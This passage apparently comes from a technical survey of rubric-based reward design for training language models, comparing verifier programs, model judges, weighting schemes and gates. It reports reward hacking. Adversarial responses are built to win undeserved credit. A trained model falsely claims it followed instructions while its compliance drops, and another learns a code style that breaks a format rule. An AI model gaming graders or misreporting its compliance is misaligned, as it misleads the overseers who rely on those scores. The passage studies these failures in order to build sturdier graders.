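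A program could grade the tone item only if the extractor passed it "true" for a courteous letter. Yu and colleagues forbid this because the program would then be checking a judgment. If the extractor misreads a figure, the value it passes will usually differ from the target and the program will catch the mistake, but if it wrongly judges a letter courteous, it passes "true", which matches the target. Hiding the target from the extractor doesn't help, because it's easy to guess that the desired answer to a yes-or-no item is "yes".

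Yu and colleagues also hide the image from the extractor and the judge. A model that can see the chart might read the answer off it and give credit for an answer the response doesn't contain.

In the tenant letter, hiding the reference from the extractor does very little, because the extractor also reads the landlord's request, which contains the figure 1,236. In the image tasks, the answer is usually in the picture, which the extractor can't see. An author who adapted the method to letters could also withhold the prompt for items that make sense without it. The author would then have to keep the figure out of the references for judgment items too, since one model marks the whole rubric in a single pass and could copy the figure from there.

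### Does the split train better models?

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of image questions, first with a reward for the exact final answer and then with RLR3. The table gives the model's average score over 15 benchmarks, which was 73.5 before training.

| Training questions | Exact-answer reward | RLR3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
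| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

The exact-answer reward had already added 2.9 to 3.9 points, so RLR3's further gains are modest, and they vary by benchmark. With the DeepVision questions, RLR3 scored higher than the exact-answer reward on nine benchmarks and lower on six. Yu and colleagues call OpenMMR the weakest case and suggest that many of its puzzles give the rubric writer only a final answer to work from, but OpenMMR has the largest gain in their own averages.

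The gains are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores by an unknown amount. RLR3 also adds items about intermediate steps, rescales the scores within each group of responses and gives essential items priority, so the gains could come from any of these changes rather than from the use of programs. The benchmarks mostly consist of questions with definite answers, so the results provide little evidence about qualities such as tone.

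### Testing the graders on bad responses

A separate audit of the grading model comes closer to measuring the programs on their own. Yu and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary responses and wrote 1,000 bad ones, in four groups of 250: responses that discussed the question without giving a final answer, off-topic responses, plausible wrong answers, and adversarial responses written to win undeserved credit. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary responses and the rate of false credit on the bad ones, in percent.

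| Set-up | Ordinary: accuracy | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Targets visible to the extractor | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No verifier programs | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Removing the programs made no real difference on ordinary responses, but it did on responses that only look like answers. A model in training will produce more of these if they earn credit. A developer who tested graders only on ordinary responses would miss this difference and conclude that the programs were a waste of effort.

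In one published case, a question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes the process at length and mentions a "main heat exchange vessel" but never names the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program returned 0. The judge gave full credit, even though its explanation noted that the word "boiler" was missing.

The last two rows of the table are nearly identical. In the third row, a program still makes the comparison, but the extractor can see the right answer. In the fourth, a judge does everything, presumably also with the right answer in view. If the program helped mainly by being exact, the third row should be much better than the fourth, but it is slightly worse. The program's main advantage is probably that it lets the language model work without knowing the answer.

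The gaps are small in absolute terms. Each group of 250 responses has fewer than 800 verdicts, at about three items per response, so the difference between 11.5% and 15.1% is at most 28 verdicts. Models also wrote the bad responses and supplied the labels, although two other models checked them.

The false-credit rates for the full method split by kind of item as follows.

| Items | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
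|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable (program) | 10.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.4 |
| Fuzzy (judge) | 13.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 13.7 |

Programs did better than the judge on three groups and clearly worse on the adversarial responses. This may be because a single extractor mistake is enough to earn full credit. If the extractor wrongly passes the right value to the program, the response gets full credit with no further check, whereas a judge can still detect that the whole answer is evasive and give half credit or none. Whatever the reason, using code for the final verdict doesn't make an item safe from manipulation.

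### Sorting by type of constraint

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler division for instructions with many requirements, such as "under 200 words, in a formal style, mentioning the warranty". Code checks length, format and keywords, and a model judges everything else. The code reads the response directly, without an extractor. A language model wrote the format and keyword checks in advance, and the researchers reviewed these short programs and found almost no errors.

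Before training anything, they tested the division on pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction better. The table shows how often each method chose the better response, split by whether the worse one broke a hard constraint (length, format, keyword) or a soft one (style, content).

| Who gives the verdicts | Hard | Soft | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
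| A 72-billion-parameter model, no long reasoning | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, the reasoning model for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The reasoning model was about half as accurate as code on hard constraints and did especially badly on length and keywords. Code was nearly useless on soft constraints, but it does better in the last column because roughly three-quarters of the pairs depended on a hard constraint.

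All of these figures are low for a choice between two responses, where guessing would be right half the time. This is probably because a tie counts as an error, and two responses often tie when each can only pass or fail. Even so, 48.1% on soft constraints supports only the claim that models check them better than code does, not the stronger conclusion that advanced models can check them reliably.

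For training, Peng and colleagues use code to check whether a response meets all the hard constraints and a reasoning model to judge, in one pass, whether it meets all the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two verdicts. This saves many calls to the model, but the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, even though the average instruction in their data has 6.2 constraints. A tenant letter that is courteous but slightly unclear would get the same soft verdict as a rude and confusing one.

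The training still worked well. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, the score of a Tulu 3 model that had not previously had reinforcement learning rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. On FollowBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, it rose from 62.0% to 68.6%. Peng and colleagues also trained models with code alone and with the reasoning model alone, and both did notably worse than the combination. Yu and colleagues made no such comparison, so this is the better evidence that dividing the verdicts helps in training. But Peng and colleagues studied instructions in which length, format and keywords are a large part of the task, and code would be much less useful for judging something like a letter of condolence.

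### Comparing responses on the subjective part

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check a prompt's objective requirements, such as a word limit, a format or the result of a calculation. These checks can either block the reward or add to it. For everything else, a model judge compares two responses.

The judge first lists the meaningful differences between the two, then writes weighted items about those differences, following a general guide to good rubrics. It gives each item a mark from −2 (much worse than the other response) to +2 (much better). A program outside the judge computes the weighted average:

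score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose letter A is much warmer than letter B but explains the rise slightly less well. If warmth has weight 3 and the explanation weight 2, A scores (3 × 2 + 2 × −1) / 5, or 0.8. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, so in training the system picks one response at random and compares the other 15 with it.

This suits items such as courtesy, because a judge may find it easier to say which of two letters is kinder than whether one is kind enough. But the group no longer shares one rubric. The judge might mark one letter on warmth and another on length, and the training procedure would then compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing.

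Liu and Wang also object that rubrics based on the responses at hand can miss requirements that all the responses break. If both letters are cold, the judge may never write an item about coldness, because it doesn't distinguish them. The programs help only with shared failures that a program can detect. Jia and colleagues report that their whole system did better than ordinary reward models, both at choosing between responses and in training, but this result doesn't show how much the pairwise comparisons contributed.

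### Giving the judge a calculator

In Liu and Wang's own system, the judge grades every item itself but can write and run short Python programs while grading. They classify items as hard rules or principles regardless of how a grader checks them, so the judge has to decide for each item whether running code would help. It can run up to three programs per response, which lets it fix one that fails. In the judge's training data, 58.9% of the gradings involved a program.

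The four systems divide the work at different times and in different places.

| System | When the path is chosen | What the program works on | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | When a model writes the rubric | A value that a model extracted | Items without a verifier |
| Peng and colleagues | When the researchers build the dataset | The whole response | All soft constraints, in one verdict |
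| Jia and colleagues | When the system derives checks from the prompt | The whole response | Which of two responses is better on each item |
| Liu and Wang | During grading | The response, through code the judge writes | Every item, with the program's output as evidence |

Liu and Wang's clearest example is a prompt that asks for college advice in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and response B contains 13. Their judge counted the letter with a program and preferred A in all six runs. A judge that could only read the responses had almost the same item in its rubric but preferred B in all six runs, once explaining that only B met the requirement.

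Even here, somebody had to choose whether capitals count, because the program couldn't. The prompt says "the letter p", but the item says "the lowercase letter 'p'", so the program ignores capitals. A response with 14 lowercase p's and one capital P would fail, although most people would say it followed the instruction.

Judges that could run code also did better on a larger test. On pairs built from IFEval, the trained judges with tools chose correctly 78.9% to 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the best judge without tools. The advantage disappeared on ordinary chat, where the best judges without tools, which were much larger models, scored higher.

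A reading-only judge can cause worse problems in training. Liu and Wang trained a model with such a judge and then tested it on the 541 IFEval prompts. The trained model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 responses, compared with one for the original model, but its actual success rate fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. In a tenant letter, such a claim could be a closing line like "this letter is under 150 words", which might persuade a reader but can't change a program's word count.

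Tools are probably only part of the explanation. A second reading-only judge produced a model that made such a claim only once and scored 75.0%, close to the 76.0% that Liu and Wang's judge achieved. A judge without tools may miss false claims, but a model won't necessarily learn to make them.

### When the hand-off fails

A program can check only the value extracted for it. Suppose a letter correctly gives the new rent as 1,236 euros in its second sentence but asks the tenant to transfer 1,263 euros in its last. The extractor has to choose one figure, and if it chooses the first, the letter gets full credit for the rent. The rubric's author can guard against this by adding a second item, such as "gives no other figure for the new rent".

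Extraction also takes training. Yu and colleagues' starting model chose the right path and verifier for only 82.0% of items and extracted the right values for 91.5% of verifiable ones. After training on verdicts from several stronger models, the figures were 100% and 96.3%. On fuzzy items, the trained model gave the same credit as the stronger models 93.1% of the time. If its 3.7% extraction error rate applied to a training group of 16 letters with four extracted values each, two or three values would be wrong. A plain search for "1 March" avoids the extractor, but it would also pass a letter saying that nothing changes on 1 March.

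Rigid matching may make a program reject a correct answer that it doesn't recognise, even when its reference value is right. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured this on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are awkward to check, for example because the answer is a set or has several equivalent forms.

| Checker | Correct answers it accepted | Wrong answers it accepted |
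|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| A more flexible program | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| The best program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| A language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| A reward model with a low pass mark | 91.7% | 46.4% |

The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but even the best one rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. The answers were chosen to be hard and were whole answers rather than rubric items, so a program that looks for a date in a letter should do much better.

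The rent raises a similar problem, because an expression verifier might read the European "1.236" as a number slightly above one and fail a correct letter. A text verifier can avoid this by accepting a list of spellings, but it gives partial credit for similar text. "1,263" shares three of its five characters with "1,236" in the same positions, so a simple edit-distance score would be 0.6. Yu and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or more as at least partly meeting an item, so a letter with the wrong rent would get partial credit. Their rules reserve the text verifier for text that the model has to read or copy, which rules out this use.

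Another remedy is to have a program grade first and a model recheck the answers the program rejects. If the best program in the table and the trained language model made independent errors, together they would accept 84% of correct answers (68.4% plus 49.5% of the remaining 31.6%), and false credit would rise from zero to 6.3%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because answer forms that cause errors in a program may well cause errors in a model too.

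Peng and colleagues found that a model judge is about half as accurate as code at marking hard constraints, while code marks nearly all soft constraints wrongly. In the tenant rubric, "gives a reason for the rise" is the item most likely to be misrouted, because a rubric writer could easily have a program check it by searching for the word "because".

The 100% that Yu and colleagues report for choosing the path measures whether the grading model follows the tag in the rubric, not whether the rubric writer attached the right verifier. Their limits on which verifiers a task may use should prevent some wrong tags, but somebody still has to read a sample of them.

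### Joining the two signals

Combining a program and a judge can also create problems that neither has alone. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe a training run in which this seems to have happened. They were teaching a small model to write tools, each consisting of a Python function and a description that tells other models what the function is called and how to use it. The reward had three parts:

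reward = format check + share of test questions answered correctly + 0.5 × judge's score

A program checked the format, including whether the function named in the description existed in the code, since a tool with the wrong name is useless.

Everything improved for the first five training steps, and the share of tools that failed the check fell from 34.9% to 2.6%. It then jumped to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. The model had started to write several small functions, and the description often named one that didn't exist. The judge was instructed to favor code that was well divided into functions, but its instructions didn't mention that the named function had to exist. A separate rule halved the judge's score when the function was missing, but the same fault was enough to fail the format check.

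Tam and colleagues calculate that if the judge gives a broken tool 0.4, the tool still earns 0.2 in total, and training makes broken tools like it more probable when most attempts in the group earn less. But elsewhere they write that a tool that failed the check never reached the judge, in which case it couldn't have earned anything. It seems more likely, as they also suggest, that the judge rewarded the multi-function style in tools that worked, and the model carried the style over to tools where it broke the naming rule.

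Their advice is sensible under either explanation, although it comes from a single failed run. If the program gives a response no credit because of a fault, the judge should also give it none, and the judge's instructions should name the fault and include an example. The program should handle anything that a rule can enforce exactly. They also recommend tracking how often responses fail each check. In their run, the average reward peaked just before the collapse, and only the separate failure rates could show which rule the model had begun to break.

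For the tenant letter, this would mean telling the judge that a letter without the new rent can't be "clear to a lay reader", however well it reads. It would also mean recording the failure rate for the date separately, so that a model doesn't appear to be improving if it writes warmer letters but starts leaving out the date.

Tam and colleagues also suggest ignoring the judge whenever the program finds a fatal fault. Tao and colleagues agree that the program should come first, but their results suggest keeping some of the reward model's signal. They combined a mathematics checker with a reward model so that answers the checker rejects score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers it accepts score between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model orders answers within each band but cannot rank a rejected answer above an accepted one. The table compares this method, without an extra adjustment they made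 for difficult problems, with the best result from adding the two scores with fixed weights.

| Method | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Separate bands | 60.8% | 69.4% |

Ranking the rejected answers contributed more than ranking the accepted ones. This makes sense if a checker rejects many answers that are right or nearly right, because scoring them all zero would give them the same reward as nonsense. Ranking rejected answers would also help when every answer in a group fails, since identical rewards give GRPO no training signal.

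The two pieces of advice are compatible, because which one applies depends on how often the program's rejections are correct. If a tool's description names a missing function, the tool is broken, and a judge's praise for it can only mislead. But if a mathematics checker rejects a third of correct answers, its rejections shouldn't be final. An author can find out which case applies by reading a few dozen responses that the program failed. If most of the rejected tenant letters do leave out the rent, the program's rejections can stand without a judge's assessment of tone.

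## How are the two kinds of item weighted and combined?

After programs and judges have graded the items, the trainer has to combine the results into one number. The weights are meant to set how much a missing fact lowers the score compared with a cold tone, but an item's influence on the score can differ greatly from the points its author gave it.

### Points, labels and fitted weights

Akyürek and colleagues let experts weight each item with any whole number from −10 to +10 except zero. Each expert first chose one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picked a number within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues say choosing the level first reduces noise, presumably because two lawyers can agree that an item is important more easily than they can agree on whether it is worth 5 or 6 points.

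Their scale also gives +1 to +3 to optional details that improve "clarity or precision" without affecting core correctness. An expert who followed that description closely would give "is clear to a lay reader" at most 3 points, one fewer than it gets in the tenant rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues used labels instead. The model that wrote each rubric marked its items as essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Labels are easy to apply, but the choice of label can change which letter scores higher. If the new rent is an essential item, a letter that gets it wrong loses 1.0. A letter that fails on both clarity and courtesy loses 1.4 if those items are important, but only 0.6 if they are optional.

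Weights can also come from data. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) fits them for coding agents, whose attempts at a task have a known outcome. It starts with weights assigned by a model, which can overemphasise secondary behaviours, then searches for the weights that best reproduce the ranking of past attempts by outcome. It adds noise to the judge's scores so that the result doesn't depend on small grading errors. The wording of the items stays the same. This method only works where outcomes are available, which for letters to tenants would mean a record of who paid the right amount.

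### A fixed sum or one overall score?

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining items. One is a fixed weighted sum, like the first score for the tenant letter. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to a 0-to-1 scale. With the second method, the judge decides how much a cold tone should count against correct figures.

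Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, with 7 to 20 items per rubric. The overall score gave the strongest results. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. They call fixed sums brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret.

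In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this experiment used the overall score.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
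| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% for rating against a reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues write that it was clearly better. Rubrics seem to have helped mainly when their writer had a good answer to work from.

A later experiment, reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), measured the effect of choosing a sum or an overall score. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and changed only how the items were combined. A language model then scored the results on *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific items, and *appropriateness*, the score on its consensus items, which were not used in training.

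| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of items that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall score beat the weighted sum by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. Changing the weights made no real difference, but only one alternative set was tested, so other weights might matter. No reward restored appropriateness to its level before training, 54.1, though the untrained model scored that high partly by giving cautious answers that miss most of what the rubrics require. The result also depends on the subject. In science, neither the overall score nor the groups recovered more than 3.2 points of the loss. Appropriateness is also an unreliable measure, because physicians disagreed on more than a fifth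 of verdicts on the consensus items.

The gain in medicine probably arises because a judge who reads the whole answer can mark it down when the main decision is missing, whereas in a sum other items can make up for the lost points. But nobody can trace a low overall score to a particular item. An overall score also leaves no obvious place for a verifier program, unless the judge receives the program's verdicts as evidence or the trainer combines the two scores afterwards.

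### Should facts outweigh style?

Gunjal and colleagues argue that factual correctness must outweigh secondary aspects such as stylistic clarity. A tenant who gets a clear, polite letter with the wrong rent will pay the wrong amount. The tenant rubric doesn't quite follow this principle. A letter that is perfect except for the rent loses 8 points and scores 24 out of 32, and so does a letter that has every fact right but is both unclear and rude. A landlord who thinks the wrong rent is worse could raise that item to 10 points or cut the two style items to 3 each.

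However, a letter can contain every correct figure and still leave its reader unsure what to pay. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. That answer would pass an item that only checks whether the response tells the user to call 911, but a frightened person may stop reading before reaching the instruction.

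The argument therefore applies only to style that pleases the reader but isn't needed to use the facts. It also doesn't justify a rule that checkable items outweigh judgment items, since spotting a veiled threat of eviction takes judgment, and such a threat is among the worst things the letter could contain. It makes more sense to weight each item by the consequences of failing it.

### How much does an item affect the score?

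An item's *nominal weight* is the number of points the rubric's author assigns to it. Its *effective weight* is the share of the variation in responses' total scores that comes from that item. If nearly every letter is courteous, a courtesy item explains little of the difference between letters' scores, however many points it carries.

The calculation is short. Let x₁ be 1 if a response meets item 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and let w₁ be the item's weight, with the same notation for the other items. The score is

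S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The *variance* of S measures how much the scores differ between responses. The *covariance* of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and a variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself. Replacing one S by the sum above gives

Var(S) = w₁Cov(x₁, S) + w₂Cov(x₂, S) + w₃Cov(x₃, S) + …

Each term on the right belongs to one item. Dividing by Var(S) turns the terms into shares that add up to 1:

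effective weight of item i = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

If the items are independent, an item moves with the total only through its own points. For an item with pass rate p, the covariance is then w × p(1 − p), so its term is w² × p(1 − p). Take three independent items from the tenant rubric, with made-up pass rates:

| Item | Points | Nominal share | Pass rate | w² × p(1 − p) | Effective weight |
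|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new rent | 8 | 50% | 90% | 64 × 0.09 = 5.76 | 57% |
| Gives a reason | 4 | 25% | 50% | 16 × 0.25 = 4.00 | 40% |
| Has a courteous tone | 4 | 25% | 98% | 16 × 0.0196 = 0.31 | 3% |

The author gave courtesy a quarter of the points, but it accounts for only 3% of the differences in score. Making it worth about 13 points would raise that share to a quarter. That would be a bad idea, because the one letter in fifty that is rude would then lose more points than a letter with the wrong rent. An item's effective weight depends on how much the current responses differ on it, so it doesn't show how much the item matters.

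Real items are seldom independent, and when they are correlated, an item's effective weight can even be negative. Suppose a letter earns 4 points for giving a reason and 2 for keeping to the word limit. Half the letters give a reason but run over the limit, and the other half keep to the limit but give no reason. Letters with a reason score 4 and the rest score 2. The formula gives the reason an effective weight of 200% and the word limit −100%, because letters that keep to the limit score lower on average. Training on these scores would push the model away from keeping to the limit, which the author meant to reward.

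Effective weight matters in training because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If all 16 letters in a group are courteous, the item adds 4 points to each, and subtracting the group's average removes those points. At a pass rate of 98%, all 16 letters pass in 72% of groups. The first requirement for a GRPO reward in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is therefore that the reward must differ whenever responses differ in quality. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of items got the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and the model.

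The effective weights also change as the model learns. If it learns to state the rent in 99% of letters, the rent item's effective weight drops from 57% to 13% and the reason item's rises to 81%. The reason item, which also rewards made-up reasons, would then account for most of the training signal.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train models that answer questions about images. They largely remove the effect of pass rates by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation for each item separately, before applying the weights. Every item that varies within the group then has the same spread, so the three independent items above would have effective weights of 67%, 17% and 17% in a group where all of them vary. An item still contributes nothing if every answer in the group gets the same verdict on it.

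### When the judge gives a degree of confidence

Some trainers score items by the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no, which makes the weights unequal in another way. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define an item's *reward gain* as its average score on responses that really meet it minus its average score on those that don't. Under a weighted sum, the item's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its gain.

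Suppose a rubric gives a letter 4 points for stating a reason and 4 for courtesy. A judge reports 95% confidence that the first item is met for letters that give a reason and 5% for letters that don't, but for courtesy it reports 70% for courteous letters and 40% for the others. The gain, which is the difference between the two confidence levels, is 0.9 for the reason and 0.3 for courtesy, so the items act as if they were worth 3.6 and 1.2 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that gains differ partly because some items are more ambiguous than others. If so, judgment items would tend to lose influence even though no one decided to reduce their weight.

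Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every item had the same gain, and the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a trainer wouldn't normally have. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that rescaling also magnifies errors. For example, raising courtesy's gain from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the judge's random errors on courtesy.

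Unequal gains can also help. When they favoured the response that truly met more items, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 86.4% when they favoured the other response. Fan and colleagues' method therefore leaves the gains unequal and limits how far any single item can separate two responses. It ranked responses better than the other methods they compared.

### Gates and vetoes

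In a weighted sum, a response can make up for any failure by meeting enough other items. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, deleting the critical recommendation from the untrained model's medical answers lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A *gate* prevents this compensation by setting the whole score to zero, or capping it, when a required item fails.

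Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if a response fails one essential item or only partly meets two. They also give zero to responses that repeat themselves in a loop, mix languages or exceed the length limit. Additional items count only if a response passes these checks.

The gate could be much harsher than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues first rescale each item's scores within the group to make small differences visible. Suppose a task has two essential items that compare text with a target, and every response scores between 0.92 and 0.99 on both. The rescaling stretches that range to 0.5–1, so only the closest match on each item counts as fully meeting it. Taken literally, the rule then gives zero to every response that isn't the best on at least one of the two. Items with yes-or-no verdicts don't have this problem.

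Gates can also remove the training signal. If a model states the new rent in only 10% of its letters, then in 43% of groups of eight, every letter omits it and scores zero. Yu and colleagues dealt with the opposite case, in which every response passes, by keeping only prompts on which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit for an essential item. This reduced one dataset from 38,870 questions to 9,551 and lowered the original model's average rubric score from 0.82 to 0.42.

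Tian and colleagues use pitfall items as vetoes. Each one describes a common error, such as mentioning an object that isn't in the image. If the error is confirmed, the response loses credit for the final answer and all other items.

In the earlier group of four letters, the one that threatened eviction still got a GRPO advantage of +0.53 despite its 6-point penalty. A veto would reduce its score to 0. The four totals would then be 32, 0, 20 and 2, with advantages of +1.40, −1.02, +0.49 and −0.87, so training would push the model away from the threatening letter more strongly than from the blank page.

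A wrong verdict lowers scores more when the item is a veto. If a judge wrongly sees a threat in 5% of good letters, a 6-point penalty lowers their average score by 0.3 points, while a veto lowers it by 1.6. In the earlier example, two of ten human graders read an offer to let the tenant leave early as a threat. A veto is safer on an item that a program can decide, such as the rent, or on a judgment item that at least two graders have checked.

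### Groups of items that must hold together

A milder version applies the gate to one part of the rubric at a time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model sorts a rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every item in the group.

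Suppose the rent, the percentage and the date form one group worth 18 points, earned only if all three are correct. A letter that omits only the date then scores 14/32 (0.44) instead of 27/32 (0.84). The value of stating the rent now depends on how often the model gets the other two right. If it gets the percentage right 90% of the time and the date 80% of the time, independently, stating the rent adds 18 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 13 points on average, compared with 8 in the plain sum. If it gets each of them right only half the time, stating the rent adds 4.5.

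The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. Appropriateness reached 36.8 with this method and 34.5 without the clauses. The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential, because a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3.

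Merging all the items into a single group gave an appropriateness score of 36.9 but lower coverage. In about two-thirds of the response groups, every response then received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them. Because the score is still a sum across groups of items, a model can also make up for failing one group by doing well on others. ProRubric's answers grew to 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's.

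### Do experts give the most weight to what matters most?

Aich and colleagues compared the weights in their 60 expert-written rubrics with simulated experts' votes on which items are essential. GPT-5.5 invented five experts for each task, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a task on emergency heart care. Aich and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between an item's weight, ignoring its sign, and its number of votes. The correlation is 1 if items with more votes always have larger weights, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones.

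In 12 rubrics, all items got the same votes, so weights and votes could not be correlated. Among the other 48, the average correlation was only 0.195, and 10 rubrics had a negative one, meaning they tended to give more weight to items the panel voted less essential. Some of these negative correlations may be due to chance, since the average is weak and each rubric has a limited number of items. More importantly, the panel was simulated and no human voted, so where it disagrees with an expert's weights, the expert may be right.

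The audit also measured the share of the score a response keeps if it meets every item except the lowest-weighted essential one. The average was 95%. For the tenant rubric, the share is 87% if the rent, the percentage and the date are the essential items, because the percentage and the date are each worth 5 of the 38 points, a total that includes the penalty for a threat.

Bad weights are hard to find by reading the items. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential items to others without changing the wording, the average correlation in the affected rubrics fell from 0.19 to −0.52, but only 1 of their 17 other measurements changed.

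### Weights that change during training

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that a fixed weight serves two conflicting purposes, recording how important an item is and determining how strongly training pushes the model to meet it. The model already always meets many important items or can't yet meet them, so their weights currently have no effect on training. The paper's method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts training weight toward items on which the model's responses currently differ.

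Across three models and two datasets, POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons with ordinary GRPO on the same rubrics, and it reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version as a baseline, which multiplies each weight by

1 + 4η × p(1 − p)

where p is the item's pass rate in the current group and η sets the strength. With η at 1, an item that half the responses meet counts double, and an item that all or none of them meet keeps its weight. For the three tenant items, the weights would become 10.9 for the rent, 8 for the reason and 4.3 for courtesy. Their effective weights would be about 39%, 59% and 1%, so the method strengthens the differences that pass rates already cause.

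This is a sensible way to speed up learning if the differences are real, but an item also has a pass rate near 50% if the judge is guessing. If the judge graded courtesy at random, the weight on that noise would double. Judgment items with many borderline responses are the most likely to have this problem.

Yazdani and colleagues (September 2026) go further and drop the points from the training reward. They use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for tests, where getting a hard question right is different evidence about a student than getting an easy one right. Each response has an unknown quality z. Each item has a difficulty b and a *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply the item separates good responses from bad ones. The probability that a response meets the item is

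Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the item, and keeps updating as the model improves. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's verdicts, starting from the assumption that most responses are near average.

Suppose two items carry equal points and both have a discrimination of 1. Stating the rent is very easy (b = −2), and giving a reason is of average difficulty (b = 0). One letter states the rent without a reason, and the other gives a reason without the rent. A weighted sum gives both letters the same score. With a standard normal prior, the item-response reward is about −0.43 for the first letter and −0.62 for the second, because failing an item that almost every letter meets is strong evidence of a bad letter.

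The table shows the average share of available points on four datasets after training Qwen3.5-4B. DIVA is another method that weights items by how much their scores vary.

| Reward | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.0% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Fixed weighted sum | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Item response | 75.5% |

The gain of 1.7 points over the fixed sum is small, and each method had only one training run, so some of it may be luck. On two other models, the share of items met was 0.2 points lower on one and 0.1 points higher on the other than with the fixed sum. The evidence that the method reduces judging is more convincing. The same estimates can be used to pick the items that are most informative about the current responses, so the judge can skip the rest. With half the items judged, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the fixed sum with all of them.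 On the medical and science datasets, the method needed about half as many judge requests as judging every item.

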